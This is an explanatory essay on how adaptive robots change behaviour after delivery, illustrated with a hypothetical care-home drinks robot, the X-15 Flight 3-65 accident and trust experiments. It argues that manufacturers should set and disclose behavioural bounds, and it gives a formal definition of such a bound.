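# Setting and disclosing limits on the behaviour of adaptive robots

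## How a robot's behaviour changes after delivery

An adaptive robot is a robot whose behaviour changes after delivery, through learning, self-adjustment or software updates. Most machines, such as dishwashers, work the same way for years, so their manuals stay accurate. An adaptive robot's manual can go out of date even while the robot does the same job in the same building, and so can what users have learned from watching it. One response is for the manufacturer to set limits that the robot's behaviour must stay within however it adapts, and to tell users what those limits are. Anyone setting such limits first needs to know what changes inside the robot, how fast, and who decides on the changes.

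A hypothetical care-home robot has a wheeled base, one arm and several cameras, and carries drinks from the kitchen to the residents. Staff can correct it by speaking to it or pushing its arm, and it learns from these corrections. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) picture humanoids doing much the same work in 2036. They argue that people can only use a robot whose behaviour they can predict, and calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

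### Sensing, policy and action

A robot works in a loop. Its sensors measure the surroundings and the robot's body, software turns the measurements into an action, motors carry the action out, and the sensors measure again. The rule for choosing the action is the policy, which Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, define as "the function that maps what the robot observes to the action it takes". Some policies are short enough to read, such as "if anything comes within half a metre, stop". Others are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, which are adjustable numbers whose values come from training on examples.

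A policy that follows instructions can be written as π(A | o). The observation o consists of the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state, such as its joint angles. For each o, the policy π gives the probability of every short sequence of actions A that the robot might take next. In the care home, o might include a view of the lounge, the words "tea for Mrs Hall" and the position of the arm, and A might be the next moment of wheel and arm movement.

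A general-purpose robot model, also called a vision-language-action model, is a policy of this sort with unusually broad training. Developers start from a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Kadam and Parsa report that one such model, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. The resulting models can act on ordinary speech. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid running Google DeepMind's model. Asked to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to the table, picks up the can and takes it to the bin. Most of these models work only from the present moment, with no record of what happened a minute earlier.

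### Five sources of change

The least visible change happens in the controller, the software that turns a target from the policy, such as "arm at this height", into motor force. A simple controller computes force = k × (target − measured position). A tray with six full cups needs a larger k than an empty one, so a self-tuning controller estimates the load from how the arm responds and can adjust k within a fraction of a second. An engineer wrote the tuning rule, but nobody approves the individual adjustments. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, mention an earlier design that becomes less stiff the harder a person pushes against it. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, put parameter adjustment on the second level of a five-level ranking that runs from fixed programs to generalist models, and say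 it allows only limited adaptation. Users will often notice nothing, because retuning is usually meant to keep the motion the same, but an arm with a larger k also presses harder on anything in its way.

Learning on the job changes a robot more deeply, because it alters the policy itself or the goal that the policy serves. A robot can learn from corrections. In the method of Losey and colleagues, a person pushes the arm while it moves, and the robot revises its estimate of what the person wants before the task is over. A robot can also learn from reward, a number that scores how an attempt went. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions. It labels each action with how much better than expected it turned out, and uses these labels to train the policy. Its developers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso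 and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Control over such learning is split between a care worker, who decides that something was wrong, and an engineer, who long before chose the learning rule that determines how the robot changes in response.

Some robots can also reorganise their own software. The standard design, MAPE-K, is a loop of four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. Suppose a splash of tea clouds one of the care-home robot's cameras. The robot detects a drop in image quality (monitor), attributes it to the camera and not to a dark corridor (analyse), decides to rely on the remaining cameras and drive at half speed (plan), and makes the switch (execute). It then records in the store how well the switch worked. All this could take seconds and need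 not involve a person. In *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics*, Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues (2025) favour an extended version, MAPLE-K, which adds a "legitimate" step to check that a plan is safe before the robot carries it out.

Many robots run on behaviour trees, which lay out actions, conditions and fallbacks as branches. A robot that goes round by the garden when the corridor is blocked, following a branch it had on the day of delivery, is reacting without reorganising its behaviour. Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, find that such prepared branches fall short when a robot has to restructure its behaviour at run time, reinterpret its mission or learn.

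A manufacturer's update can change all of a robot's behaviour overnight, at a time the manufacturer chooses. Kadam and Parsa cite NVIDIA's figures for two successive releases of its GR00T model for humanoids. On one humanoid, the original release followed spoken or written instructions 46.6% of the time, and the next release did so 93.3% of the time. Following instructions twice as often makes the robot better, but its users also have to unlearn habits they formed with the earlier version.

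Learning and updating can happen at the same time. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) connected 16 two-armed robots to one shared policy and set them eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. A central learner updated the policy using pooled data from the robots' attempts and occasional human interventions, and periodically sent the new version to every robot. The average success rate reached 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world practice. The reward was 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, so a clumsy success scored as well as a graceful one. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with 96 robots, in which individual machines may run different versions of the policy during learning, so two care homes with the same model of robot could see different behaviour at the same time.

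Even if a general-purpose robot model's parameters never change after delivery, its behaviour varies immediately with each new instruction or scene. Anyone who speaks to the robot or moves the furniture can therefore change what it does. These changes can be unwanted. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to a scene.

### Is a fixed model adaptive?

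Whether to call this last case adaptation is partly a question of wording, but the choice matters. If every response to a new scene counts, nearly every robot with a sensor is adaptive, including a vacuum cleaner that turns at a wall. A robot could store a year of staff corrections in a text file and still count as unchanging if only changed parameters qualify. The choice also matters legally, since the EU Machinery Regulation uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" without defining it.

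Researchers disagree about whether a robot adapts when its behaviour changes but its parameters stay fixed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, call this adaptation. They write the policy as π_θ(A | h, C), where θ stands for the parameters, h for the history of the current attempt and C for the context (instructions, demonstrations, corrections and memories of earlier attempts). Changing C changes how the robot acts, even though θ stays the same. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) takes the opposite view of a closely related case. After a shift in the workspace, a frozen model missed both of its grasps, and a single sentence of correction restored success. The paper nevertheless concludes that "nothing is learned", because the robot replays the correction as given and needs a new sentence after the next shift. An older formal definition, in *Adapting Quality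 Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (2019), is stricter still. It reserves "self-adaptive" for a system that generates a sequence of improved versions of itself, which would seem to exclude the manufacturer's updates too.

Persistence seems to be the best basis for deciding whether a robot has adapted. If the robot is returned to the scene it faced on the day of delivery, given the same instruction, and acts as it did then, allowing for some randomness in its output, its way of acting has not changed, however varied its behaviour has been in between. If it acts differently because it has kept a note of last month's corrections, it has adapted, even if its parameters are unchanged. Huang and colleagues support this distinction by noting that where a robot stores what it has picked up and how long it keeps it are separate matters. A memory outside the network can last indefinitely, while a change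 to the parameters can vanish at the end of a task. A care-home manager who asks only whether the parameters are fixed will therefore not learn much, and it is more useful to ask what the robot keeps.

On this test, a general-purpose robot model is adaptive if it has lasting memory or receives updates, and otherwise it is not. Few models are likely to stay unchanged for long, because developers release new versions so often. Users of an unchanged model still face much the same difficulty, since nobody in the care home has seen how the robot will respond to a new request. A limit that held for every instruction and every scene would help them too.

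### One correction, many rooms

In room 12, the care-home robot stops a metre from Mrs Hall, who has a bad shoulder and cannot reach her cup of tea. A care worker says, "Bring it closer to her." The robot moves to half a metre away, Mrs Hall takes her tea, and the care worker leaves satisfied.

The robot's behaviour in room 15 depends on how it stored the lesson. Losey and colleagues represent the robot's goal as a weighted sum of features of the task, and treat a correction as evidence about the weights. In a simplified example, the robot scores a stopping distance of d metres as −(w × d + 1/d), where the first term penalises distance, the second penalises crowding, and w is the weight on distance. The score is highest at d = 1/√w. With w = 1, the robot stops at one metre. Correcting it to half a metre raises w to 4. Because the formula doesn't refer to room 12 or to Mrs Hall, the robot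 now stops half a metre from everybody, including the man in room 15 who startles easily and the woman in room 20 with a walking frame beside her chair.

Losey and colleagues count this kind of spread as an advantage because a robot corrected to pass closer to one table will pass closer to a second table without another push. They worry more about what they call unintended learning. A person who pushes a robot's arm closer to the table may also lower it a little by accident, and a robot that treats the whole movement as deliberate will learn to carry cups low. Their remedy is to update only the one feature that best matches the push, which doesn't limit where the robot applies the change.

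Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, define a correction's reach as the set of situations to which it should apply, and show that a single correction reveals little about its reach. Their robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and the person says, "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from laptops or away from edges. Both rules fit the correction, and they give different results only when somebody moves the laptop. "Closer to her" is similarly ambiguous, since it could apply to Mrs Hall alone, residents with weak arms, anyone in an armchair, or everyone.

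Methods that store spoken feedback face the same choice. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026), a language model paraphrases each piece of feedback to remove details too specific to the task, and also tries to extract a more general correction. That is sensible for most feedback, but a paraphrase might drop a detail like "her". A correction can also work at first but prove inadequate when the surroundings change. This happened in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), where people typed corrections to teach a robot a preset preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The method did arrive at the right preference by the end of the sequence, after further corrections. In the care home, the person able to give the next correction may be a resident who finds the robot unexpectedly close to her knees.

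Zhang and colleagues' robot relies on memory when a situation is nearly identical to an earlier one. Otherwise, it combines memory with broader rules, giving more weight to whichever has better predicted past feedback. In simulation, it asked fewer questions than language-model agents with lasting memories, though some of those agents took fewer wrong actions. Zhang and colleagues regard reliable adaptation to changing requirements as unsolved.

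### What is in use in 2026

Most robots at work today adapt little or not at all. Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Rachman and colleagues describe most deployed robots as single-purpose machines for repetitive jobs. The care-home robot is more like professional service robots. Companies sold almost 250,000 of these in 2025, 24% more than the year before, and nearly half were for transport and logistics, according to another IFR release reported in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The same release counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids, most of them in specialised uses and often with a person controlling them remotely. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 humanoid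 shipments for 2026, but the IFR's figure excludes humanoids under 140 centimetres, so the two are not fully comparable.

Self-tuning controllers and manufacturers' updates are now routine, while general-purpose robot models are still in trials. Parada said in July 2026 that Google DeepMind's action models were available to early-access partners, and in November Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reported on factory tests of the company's technology. Kube and colleagues checked 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use and found that even the best met only a fraction of them.

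Some real robots now learn while they work, but mainly in research projects such as the fleets of 16 and 96. Sartaj and colleagues present their work on self-reconfiguring robots as an agenda for 2030, and they still list the verification of adaptive behaviour as an open problem. A robot that learns manners from care-home staff is also still a research project. The stored-feedback method worked on tabletop tasks, and all of Zhang and colleagues' evidence comes from simulated robots and simulated people.

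## The argument for setting limits and telling users about them

Nobody can write a manual for what a learning robot will do next year. A manufacturer can still tell users what the robot will never do, and the case for that rests on five premises:

1. People stay safe around a machine by predicting it.
2. When a machine adapts, what people have seen of it and read about it become unreliable guides.
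3. Nobody can foretell exactly what an adaptive robot will do, but its manufacturer can fix a set of behaviours that it will stay within.
4. Users do not work out that set correctly by themselves.
5. Users who know the set can choose how close to stand, which tasks to hand over and how much to supervise.

The conclusion is that manufacturers should set a behavioural bound and disclose it. This is a stated limit on what the robot may do, and it must hold, under stated assumptions, for every change the robot's adaptation can produce. A bound can protect people who have never heard of it, so disclosure needs its own justification, and most of the argument is about that.

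### Safety by prediction

People who work near a forklift learn how it swings round corners, and they stand somewhere else. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, put a number on this kind of knowledge. They call a robot predictable if someone who knows the task and the surroundings can anticipate its motion, and they score a finished movement as

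M = (1/N) × log p(ξ | g, s)

Here ξ is the path the robot took, divided into N steps; g is the robot's goal; s is the situation; and p is the probability that the observer would have given that path beforehand. Suppose a care-home resident thinks the drinks robot has a 90% chance of stopping a metre from her chair and a 5% chance of stopping half a metre away. If the path is treated as a single step, stopping at one metre scores log 0.9, or about −0.1, while stopping at half a metre scores about −3.0.

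Some safety measures work even when people cannot predict what a robot will do. A light, slow, padded arm does little damage to somebody who never saw it coming, and a cage around a factory robot protects people who are not paying attention. Prediction is also not enough on its own, since a robot can hit people hard in a predictable way, as Pagliarani and colleagues point out. But a robot that hands people cups of tea cannot work inside a cage. The more closely a robot works with people, the more their safety depends on knowing where to put their hands and feet, so the first premise is strongest for robots like the one in the care home.

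### A fixed picture of a changing robot

In this score, p belongs to the person and ξ to the robot. When the robot adapts, ξ changes but p may not. Since the care worker corrected it in room 12, the robot has also stopped half a metre from the man in room 15, who still expects a metre. For him the score has dropped from −0.1 to −3.0, although the robot is doing what it learned to do. The care worker at least knows that she corrected the robot, but her colleague on the night shift doesn't know about the correction.

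Adaptation can also narrow the gap between what a user expects and what the robot does. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest using people's corrections as evidence of what motion they would find predictable, and a robot that learns from those corrections should come to move more as the person correcting it expects. A self-tuning controller also usually keeps the motion looking the same. So a user's old understanding of the robot will often still be right. But the user can't tell from that understanding when it has become wrong, and for a while may not be able to tell from the robot's behaviour either.

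### Flight 3-65

NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15 experimental rocket planes from 1959 to 1968. Pilots of the first two could select the gains of the control system, which determine how strongly it responds to an error. The third had the MH-96, a controller that set its own gains. It raised them in thin air, where the control surfaces have little to push against, and lowered them as the air thickened. On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew this aircraft on its 65th flight.

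Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments. He went on with a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre but overshot the intended angles, and the nose began to drift to the right. The control room had no heading display. The flight controller told Adams that he was in "real good shape" thirty-six seconds before Adams reported a spin.

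Adams got out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, a biography of the pilot, he had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Then the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that moved the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could go. The system's gain failed to drop as the air grew denser. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft broke up, and Adams died.

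The self-adjusting controller, the MH-96, destroyed the aircraft but did not start the accident. The accident board found that it had caused the break-up, but attributed the earlier drift to distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. The board's two major recommendations were a heading indicator for the control room and a medical test for pilots, and neither concerned the controller. NASA's later reanalysis placed less blame on the pilot, but did not shift that blame to the MH-96. Barshi and colleagues name as causes the managers' failure to require environmental tests of the experiment, and the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to alert Adams. They list the MH-96 among the contributing factors, because engineers already knew that it tended to oscillate near maximum gain.

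This makes the flight weaker evidence about adaptation than its reputation suggests. It is also a single case. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. Several of the changes that misled people that day had been made by other people. According to NASA (2015), engineers added and moved switches until the three X-15s had different instrument panels and slightly different emergency procedures. On Adams's aircraft they had also given one vital instrument a second mode, with no clear sign of which mode was on, and he seems to have read it as if it were in the other mode. The experiment's motor had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and its designers had assumed that it would be fine higher up. In both cases people relied on earlier observations that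 no longer applied, even though no learning was involved.

The MH-96 does give the second premise some independent support. According to NASA, it had worked well on earlier flights. Its oscillation seemed harmless to people who considered the controller alone, but became deadly in combination with other failures. A controller that sets its own gains responds differently in different conditions, so the MH-96's good record in the usual conditions was a poor guide to how it would behave in an unplanned dive.

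### Fixing a set without a forecast

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, discuss robots that go on acquiring new skills throughout their working lives. A robot's purpose limits the settings in which it will work, they argue, but nobody can fully anticipate what it will learn there. It may seem odd, then, to promise anything about its behaviour.

In the stopping-distance example, the manufacturer can promise a minimum distance without predicting how staff will correct the robot. The robot stops at d = 1/√w metres, where w is a weight that staff corrections raise or lower. Nobody knows what w will be after a year in the home, but if the software caps w at 4, d cannot fall below half a metre. The manufacturer could instead leave w free and add a separate check that raises any shorter distance to half a metre.

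The promise depends on assumptions, such as that the cameras see the person, the brakes work and she doesn't lean forward at the last moment. Pagliarani and colleagues list ways active safety measures fail, including losing sight of the surroundings, wrongly predicting human movement and receiving delayed feedback. The promise also depends on what the limit applies to. The MH-96's gain had a maximum, but the oscillation occurred at or near that maximum, so limiting an internal setting had not limited the aircraft's motion.

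When NASA's engineers designed an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, they kept a fixed-gain controller as the base and added a simple adaptive part tied directly to classical measures of stability. In 2013 they tested it on an F/A-18 jet, flying more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. Jeb Orr, who worked on the X-15 reanalysis, told NASA that an old mathematical technique had helped to explain the X-15's oscillation, and that designers relying only on simulation might have missed it. Some behaviour of adaptive systems is easier to foresee than it looks if designers do the analysis.

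The third premise is most secure for things that a manufacturer can measure, such as distance, speed and force, and less secure for a promise that the robot will always be considerate. Van Lier and colleagues think a robot can't be fully aligned with human values, and propose making sure that the remaining failures are rare and minor. They compare this to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, but the designer can make sure they don't fall far or land on anything hard without predicting what any particular child will do next.

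### What people infer for themselves

Disclosure matters most when users can't work out a robot's limits by watching it. The best-known evidence that they can't is a Georgia Tech experiment reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. It guided half of the 26 participants in the main experiment badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes it going into the wrong room and circling twice before it reached the right one.

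The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door found the robot lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot rather than leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

The study had 42 participants, including those in smaller follow-up trials. Some saw the robot stop and heard from an experimenter that it had broken down, and they followed it too. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some went where it pointed, towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

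These results are striking, but the samples are small. All thirteen people whom the robot had just guided badly still followed it, which is statistically compatible with about a fifth of people in general refusing to. Most of the volunteers were students, and they knew they were in an experiment, though not what it was about. In the main trials the robot was also pointing to a real exit, so following it was not absurd.

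Other results from the same researchers suggest the opposite. Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation task. The study closest to a replication is a later virtual evacuation that Wagner (2021) describes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*. Some participants met a robot that offered to lead them all the way out, and others met robots that stood at junctions and directed them from one to the next. The percentages are the shares of participants who followed.

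| Situation in Wagner's virtual evacuation | Robot leads the way | Robots direct from junctions |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | under 12% | 3% |

The right-hand column is arguably the fairer comparison, because the 2016 robot stood and pointed. In that column, only 19% followed the robot after it made a mistake. Wagner reports that physical experiments meant to check his group's simulations have had mixed results. He knew of only one other group that had tried a physical robot on people in an evacuation, and that robot influenced about 12% of them.

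Danger may explain part of the gap. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people trust a faulty robot more when they feel at risk, possibly because they hand it responsibility. If so, a user's estimate of what a robot can do depends on how frightened the user is, which is unrelated to the robot's abilities.

None of these robots was adaptive, but one experiment comes closer. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which people took turns with a humanoid robot to pick bricks of different values. At the start of each session, the experimenter told them that a new program controlled the robot, so earlier games wouldn't show how it would behave. On the first move they could see a brick of the highest value, but when the robot indicated another brick that they couldn't see, they took that one about 30% of the time. They may have trusted the robot too readily, or just been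 polite.

The evidence supports a modest version of the fourth premise. After a robot makes an error, people sometimes still trust it far too much and sometimes stop using it, and the setting seems to matter as much as the robot's record. No experiment here asked people to state a robot's limits, so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that people who misplace their trust also misjudge those limits.

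### Choosing distance, tasks and supervision

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the evacuation researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". A third possibility is to limit the robot's behaviour and tell people the limit, which gives them information they can use before anything goes wrong.

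Suppose the care-home manager learns that the robot never exceeds half a metre per second near people and never stops closer than half a metre. She can work out that someone who steps into the corridor a metre in front of it has about two seconds to get out of the way, which is enough for most staff but not for the woman in room 20 with the walking frame. The manager therefore has the frame moved to the far side of the woman's chair, away from the robot's route. If the manufacturer makes no promise about hot liquids, she gives the robot only cold drinks to carry. If the promise covers only the lounge and corridors, she has a member of staff accompany the robot into bedrooms. Without this information, staff might supervise every delivery, which would waste the robot, or supervise none.

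Information can also raise trust without improving judgement. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) ran a simulated emergency in which a robot directed people one way while a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. A leaflet about limits could likewise reassure readers without helping them judge where to stand. The fifth premise therefore depends on how the manufacturer tells people about the limits. One test is whether people who read about a strict limit arrange the room differently from people who read about a loose one.

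### Limits too wide or too tight

A limit that covers everything a robot might learn is useful if it settles a decision, even if it is too loose to describe what the robot will usually do. A rule that the robot must stop at least half a metre from a resident is enough to keep it off her knees, and the manager can rely on that without knowing exactly where it will stop. The rule does not tell Mrs Hall whether her tea will arrive within reach or on the far side of the room. The manager still needs an ordinary description of the robot's current habits, which can be wrong without anyone getting hurt.

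Manufacturers can also set a tighter limit by applying it to fewer situations. Pagliarani and colleagues say that a safety claim should specify the users, task, environment and kinds of contact it covers, because a force that one person can tolerate may injure another. A separate limit for each room would be more informative than a single limit for the whole building, but staff would have more to remember.

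Tight limits can also make a robot less useful. A one-metre minimum distance would have protected the man in room 15, but it would have left Mrs Hall without her tea. Pagliarani and colleagues observe that robots that only avoid people may stop or back away so often that people cannot work with them. A safety check that acts only at the last moment can also interrupt the robot abruptly. Where the concern is injury, designers can reduce these problems by limiting speed and contact force instead of distance, which may let the robot come close enough to hand over a cup. Some usefulness will still be lost, which seems worth accepting when the robot could break someone's hip but hard to justify when the only risk is a cold drink.

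Manufacturers could retest a robot after every change instead of setting limits. This is a serious alternative for software updates, because each update has a date and the old version can keep running until the new one passes. It works much less well for a robot that learns within a few hours, and a controller that retunes itself in a fraction of a second has changed again before any test could begin. Testing also has to sample the right conditions, as the wingtip motor showed. Finally, the manufacturer would have to tell users each new result, whereas users need no new information if a limit still holds after the change.

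### Responsibility for what a robot has learned

Suppose the robot stops half a metre from the man in room 15, and he startles and falls. The care worker gave the correction that brought it so close, but she meant it for Mrs Hall. The engineer chose a learning rule that spreads corrections from room to room, but had never heard of either resident. The manager let the robot into both rooms. Each had some control and some knowledge, but none had enough of both to be plainly at fault. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Van Lier and colleagues include accountability for harm among the concerns that highly autonomous robots raise.

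A limit closes part of the gap. The manufacturer promised that the robot would stay at least half a metre away, whatever anyone taught it. If it had come within 30 centimetres, the manufacturer would be responsible, regardless of who had made which corrections. But the robot came no closer than half a metre, so the limit held. Disclosure could then work against users, because the manufacturer can reply that it told the home how close the robot might come and that the home should have kept it out of room 15.

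The X-15 shows why this worry is reasonable. Engineers knew that the MH-96 could oscillate, and the pilot, Adams, was supposed to switch it off when he changed to direct manual control, but he seems to have forgotten. If a known hazard and an instruction were enough to transfer responsibility, much of it would fall on Adams, who was handling several malfunctions at once. Barshi and colleagues judge that his workload was extremely high and that he very likely couldn't recognise the control problems.

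A fairer rule is that disclosure shifts responsibility to users only for choices they could really make. The manager can decide where the robot goes and where a walking frame stands, so it is reasonable to hold her responsible for those decisions. A resident with dementia can't be expected to remember a stopping distance, and neither she nor the staff can be expected to make up for a limit the manufacturer set badly. Keeping the limits secret wouldn't protect any of them, because they would face the same robot with less information.

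### Robots that always give way

People might take advantage of a robot they know will always yield. Staff in a hurry could cut in front of it all day, and a bored visitor could pin it in a corner. Some people argue for yielding, partly because of the evacuation experiment. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), for example, cites overtrust as one reason robots in an emergency should keep out of people's way and not try to lead them.

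Keeping the limit secret would do little to prevent people from exploiting it, since anyone who shares a corridor with the robot will discover within days that it stops for them. Choosing the limit carefully helps more. A robot that promises never to push a person, rather than always to back away, can stand its ground, ask to pass or call a member of staff. People can still exploit this limit, mostly by delaying the robot. If it is carrying medicine, the delay matters, and the home would need a person as backup. But there is no need to prevent a resident from sending the robot away by holding up a hand, even if she has learned that this always works.

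### When opacity is best for the team

The most theoretical challenge comes from Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, who prove that a robot sometimes helps its human partner most by concealing what it can do. In their model the two share a goal, and both know it. The robot has a type, such as "capable" or "confused", which stays fixed and which only the robot knows. The person knows how common each type is and updates this belief by watching the robot move. Both act at the same moment, for a set number of steps. The best joint plan maximises

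V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σ b(θ) × V(s′, b′)

where s is the state of the task, r(s) the reward there, and b(θ) the probability that the person gives to type θ. The sum runs over the types, and s′ and b′ are the state and belief one step later. The maximum is over the person's action and an action for each type of robot. The robot is opaque if the person ends up with the same belief whichever type it is.

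In their example, a person and a robot share a position on a line from 0 to 2. They earn 1 point for finishing at the near block, at 0, and 2 points for finishing at the far block, at 2. They start at 0.6 and have five steps. In each step, the person can move them 0.2 in either direction and a capable robot can move them 0.1 in either direction, but a confused robot can only move them 0.1 towards the near block. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. Going for the near block earns a certain 1 point. Going for the far block works only with a capable robot, so it earns an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. The best plan is for both types of robot to head for the near block, and the person never learns which type the robot was.

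The result depends on how fast the person learns. Someone who could identify the robot from its first move could start towards the far block and turn back if the robot proved confused, and would average 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. The person in the example learns too slowly to do this. Sagheb and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations, where opacity is best more often when the interaction is short or the person learns slowly or forgets. They also tested 43 people, who shared control of a simulated car or built a block tower with a robot arm. In these short tasks, people scored higher with opaque robots and liked them about as much as transparent ones.

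Most of these conditions don't hold in a care home. Staff work with the robot for months, and in the model transparency works better as interactions get longer. An adaptive robot's type also doesn't stay fixed. Most importantly, transparency has a drawback in the model because the robot has to use movements to achieve it, whereas a manufacturer can state a limit before the robot moves. The finding about forgetful partners may still apply to some residents, which is a reason to give the information to staff rather than have the robot convey it through its movements at every bedside.

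Although the robot in the example is opaque, the person can predict its movement perfectly without knowing its type, because both types do the same thing. A behavioural bound similarly lets users rely on the half metre without knowing what the robot has learned.

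## What counts as a limit on behaviour

A care-home manager who is told that "the robot never stops less than half a metre from a person" might still wonder whether this applies after next month's software update, in a dark corridor, or when the person is the one moving. To define a behavioural limit exactly, the manufacturer has to settle such questions in advance.

### The definition

Let θ stand for everything about the robot that adaptation can change, including the network's parameters, its stored notes of past corrections, its controller settings and its software version. Θ is the set of all values that θ can reach. E is the set of situations the promise covers, such as "indoors, on a dry floor, with working cameras". At time t, x_t is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a_t is the robot's action. S is the set of permitted combinations of state and action. A behavioural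 bound is the claim that

(x_t, a_t) ∈ S for every time t, every situation in E and every sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … drawn from Θ

In the stopping-distance example, θ is the weight w, Θ contains every w up to the cap of 4, and S contains every combination in which the robot does not halt within half a metre of a person.

The definition refers to sequences because a robot's policy can change in the middle of a task. Suppose a robot passes oncoming people on the left under one version of its policy and on the right under the next. Either version is safe if the robot sticks to it, but a robot that switches while passing someone may steer into them. Testing each version separately would not reveal this risk.

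A robot can also be inside S now but unable to stay there. If it is one metre from a resident and moving towards them at three metres per second, it has not yet broken a half-metre limit, but it probably can't stop in time. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set of states that the robot can always avoid leaving, and call such a set forward invariant. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) define one for a factory arm in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. They predict how close the arm and a person would come if the arm braked now, and require that distance to exceed a margin.

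### Claims that resemble a bound

A prediction describes what the robot will probably do with its present settings. For example, "It usually stops a metre away" is useful to know, but one correction can make it false without anyone breaking a promise.

A capability claim is about what a robot can do. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, contain many such claims. According to the Beijing Daily article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a humanoid should succeed at least 90% of the time when picking up rigid objects with one arm, and at least 85% of the time with fragile or easily deformed ones. It should also walk steadily at 1 metre per second or more. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on motion control, calls the standards' figures a floor and not a ceiling. A speed limit is a ceiling, and the same robot can have both. For example,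 it may be able to walk at 1 metre per second but be limited to half that speed beside a person.

Intended use describes what buyers should do with the machine. The white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends defining each task in detail, including, for example, its expected inputs, steps and possible failures, so that users know what a system can and cannot do. That helps, but the words "for carrying drinks" in a manual describe a limit on the robot's behaviour only if something in the robot makes it refuse when a resident asks it to fetch a kettle.

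An average success rate doesn't show how a robot fails. A robot that delivers 95% of its cups may leave the rest in the kitchen or spill them on people. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore advise developers in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* to define task success and safety violations separately before they test a robot.

### Places, tasks, conditions and meanings

Limits on space are the easiest to picture. The care-home robot might never enter the stairwell, and a mechanical stop might keep its arm from swinging behind it whatever the software does. Other spatial limits depend on where people are. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a factory robot with a laser scanner that watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when a person enters the protective field and runs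 at full speed when the warning field is clear. In between, it multiplies its speed by

s = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

where d is the distance to the person, d₀ the edge of the protective field and d₁ the edge of the warning field. With edges at one and three metres, the robot moves at half speed when somebody is two metres away.

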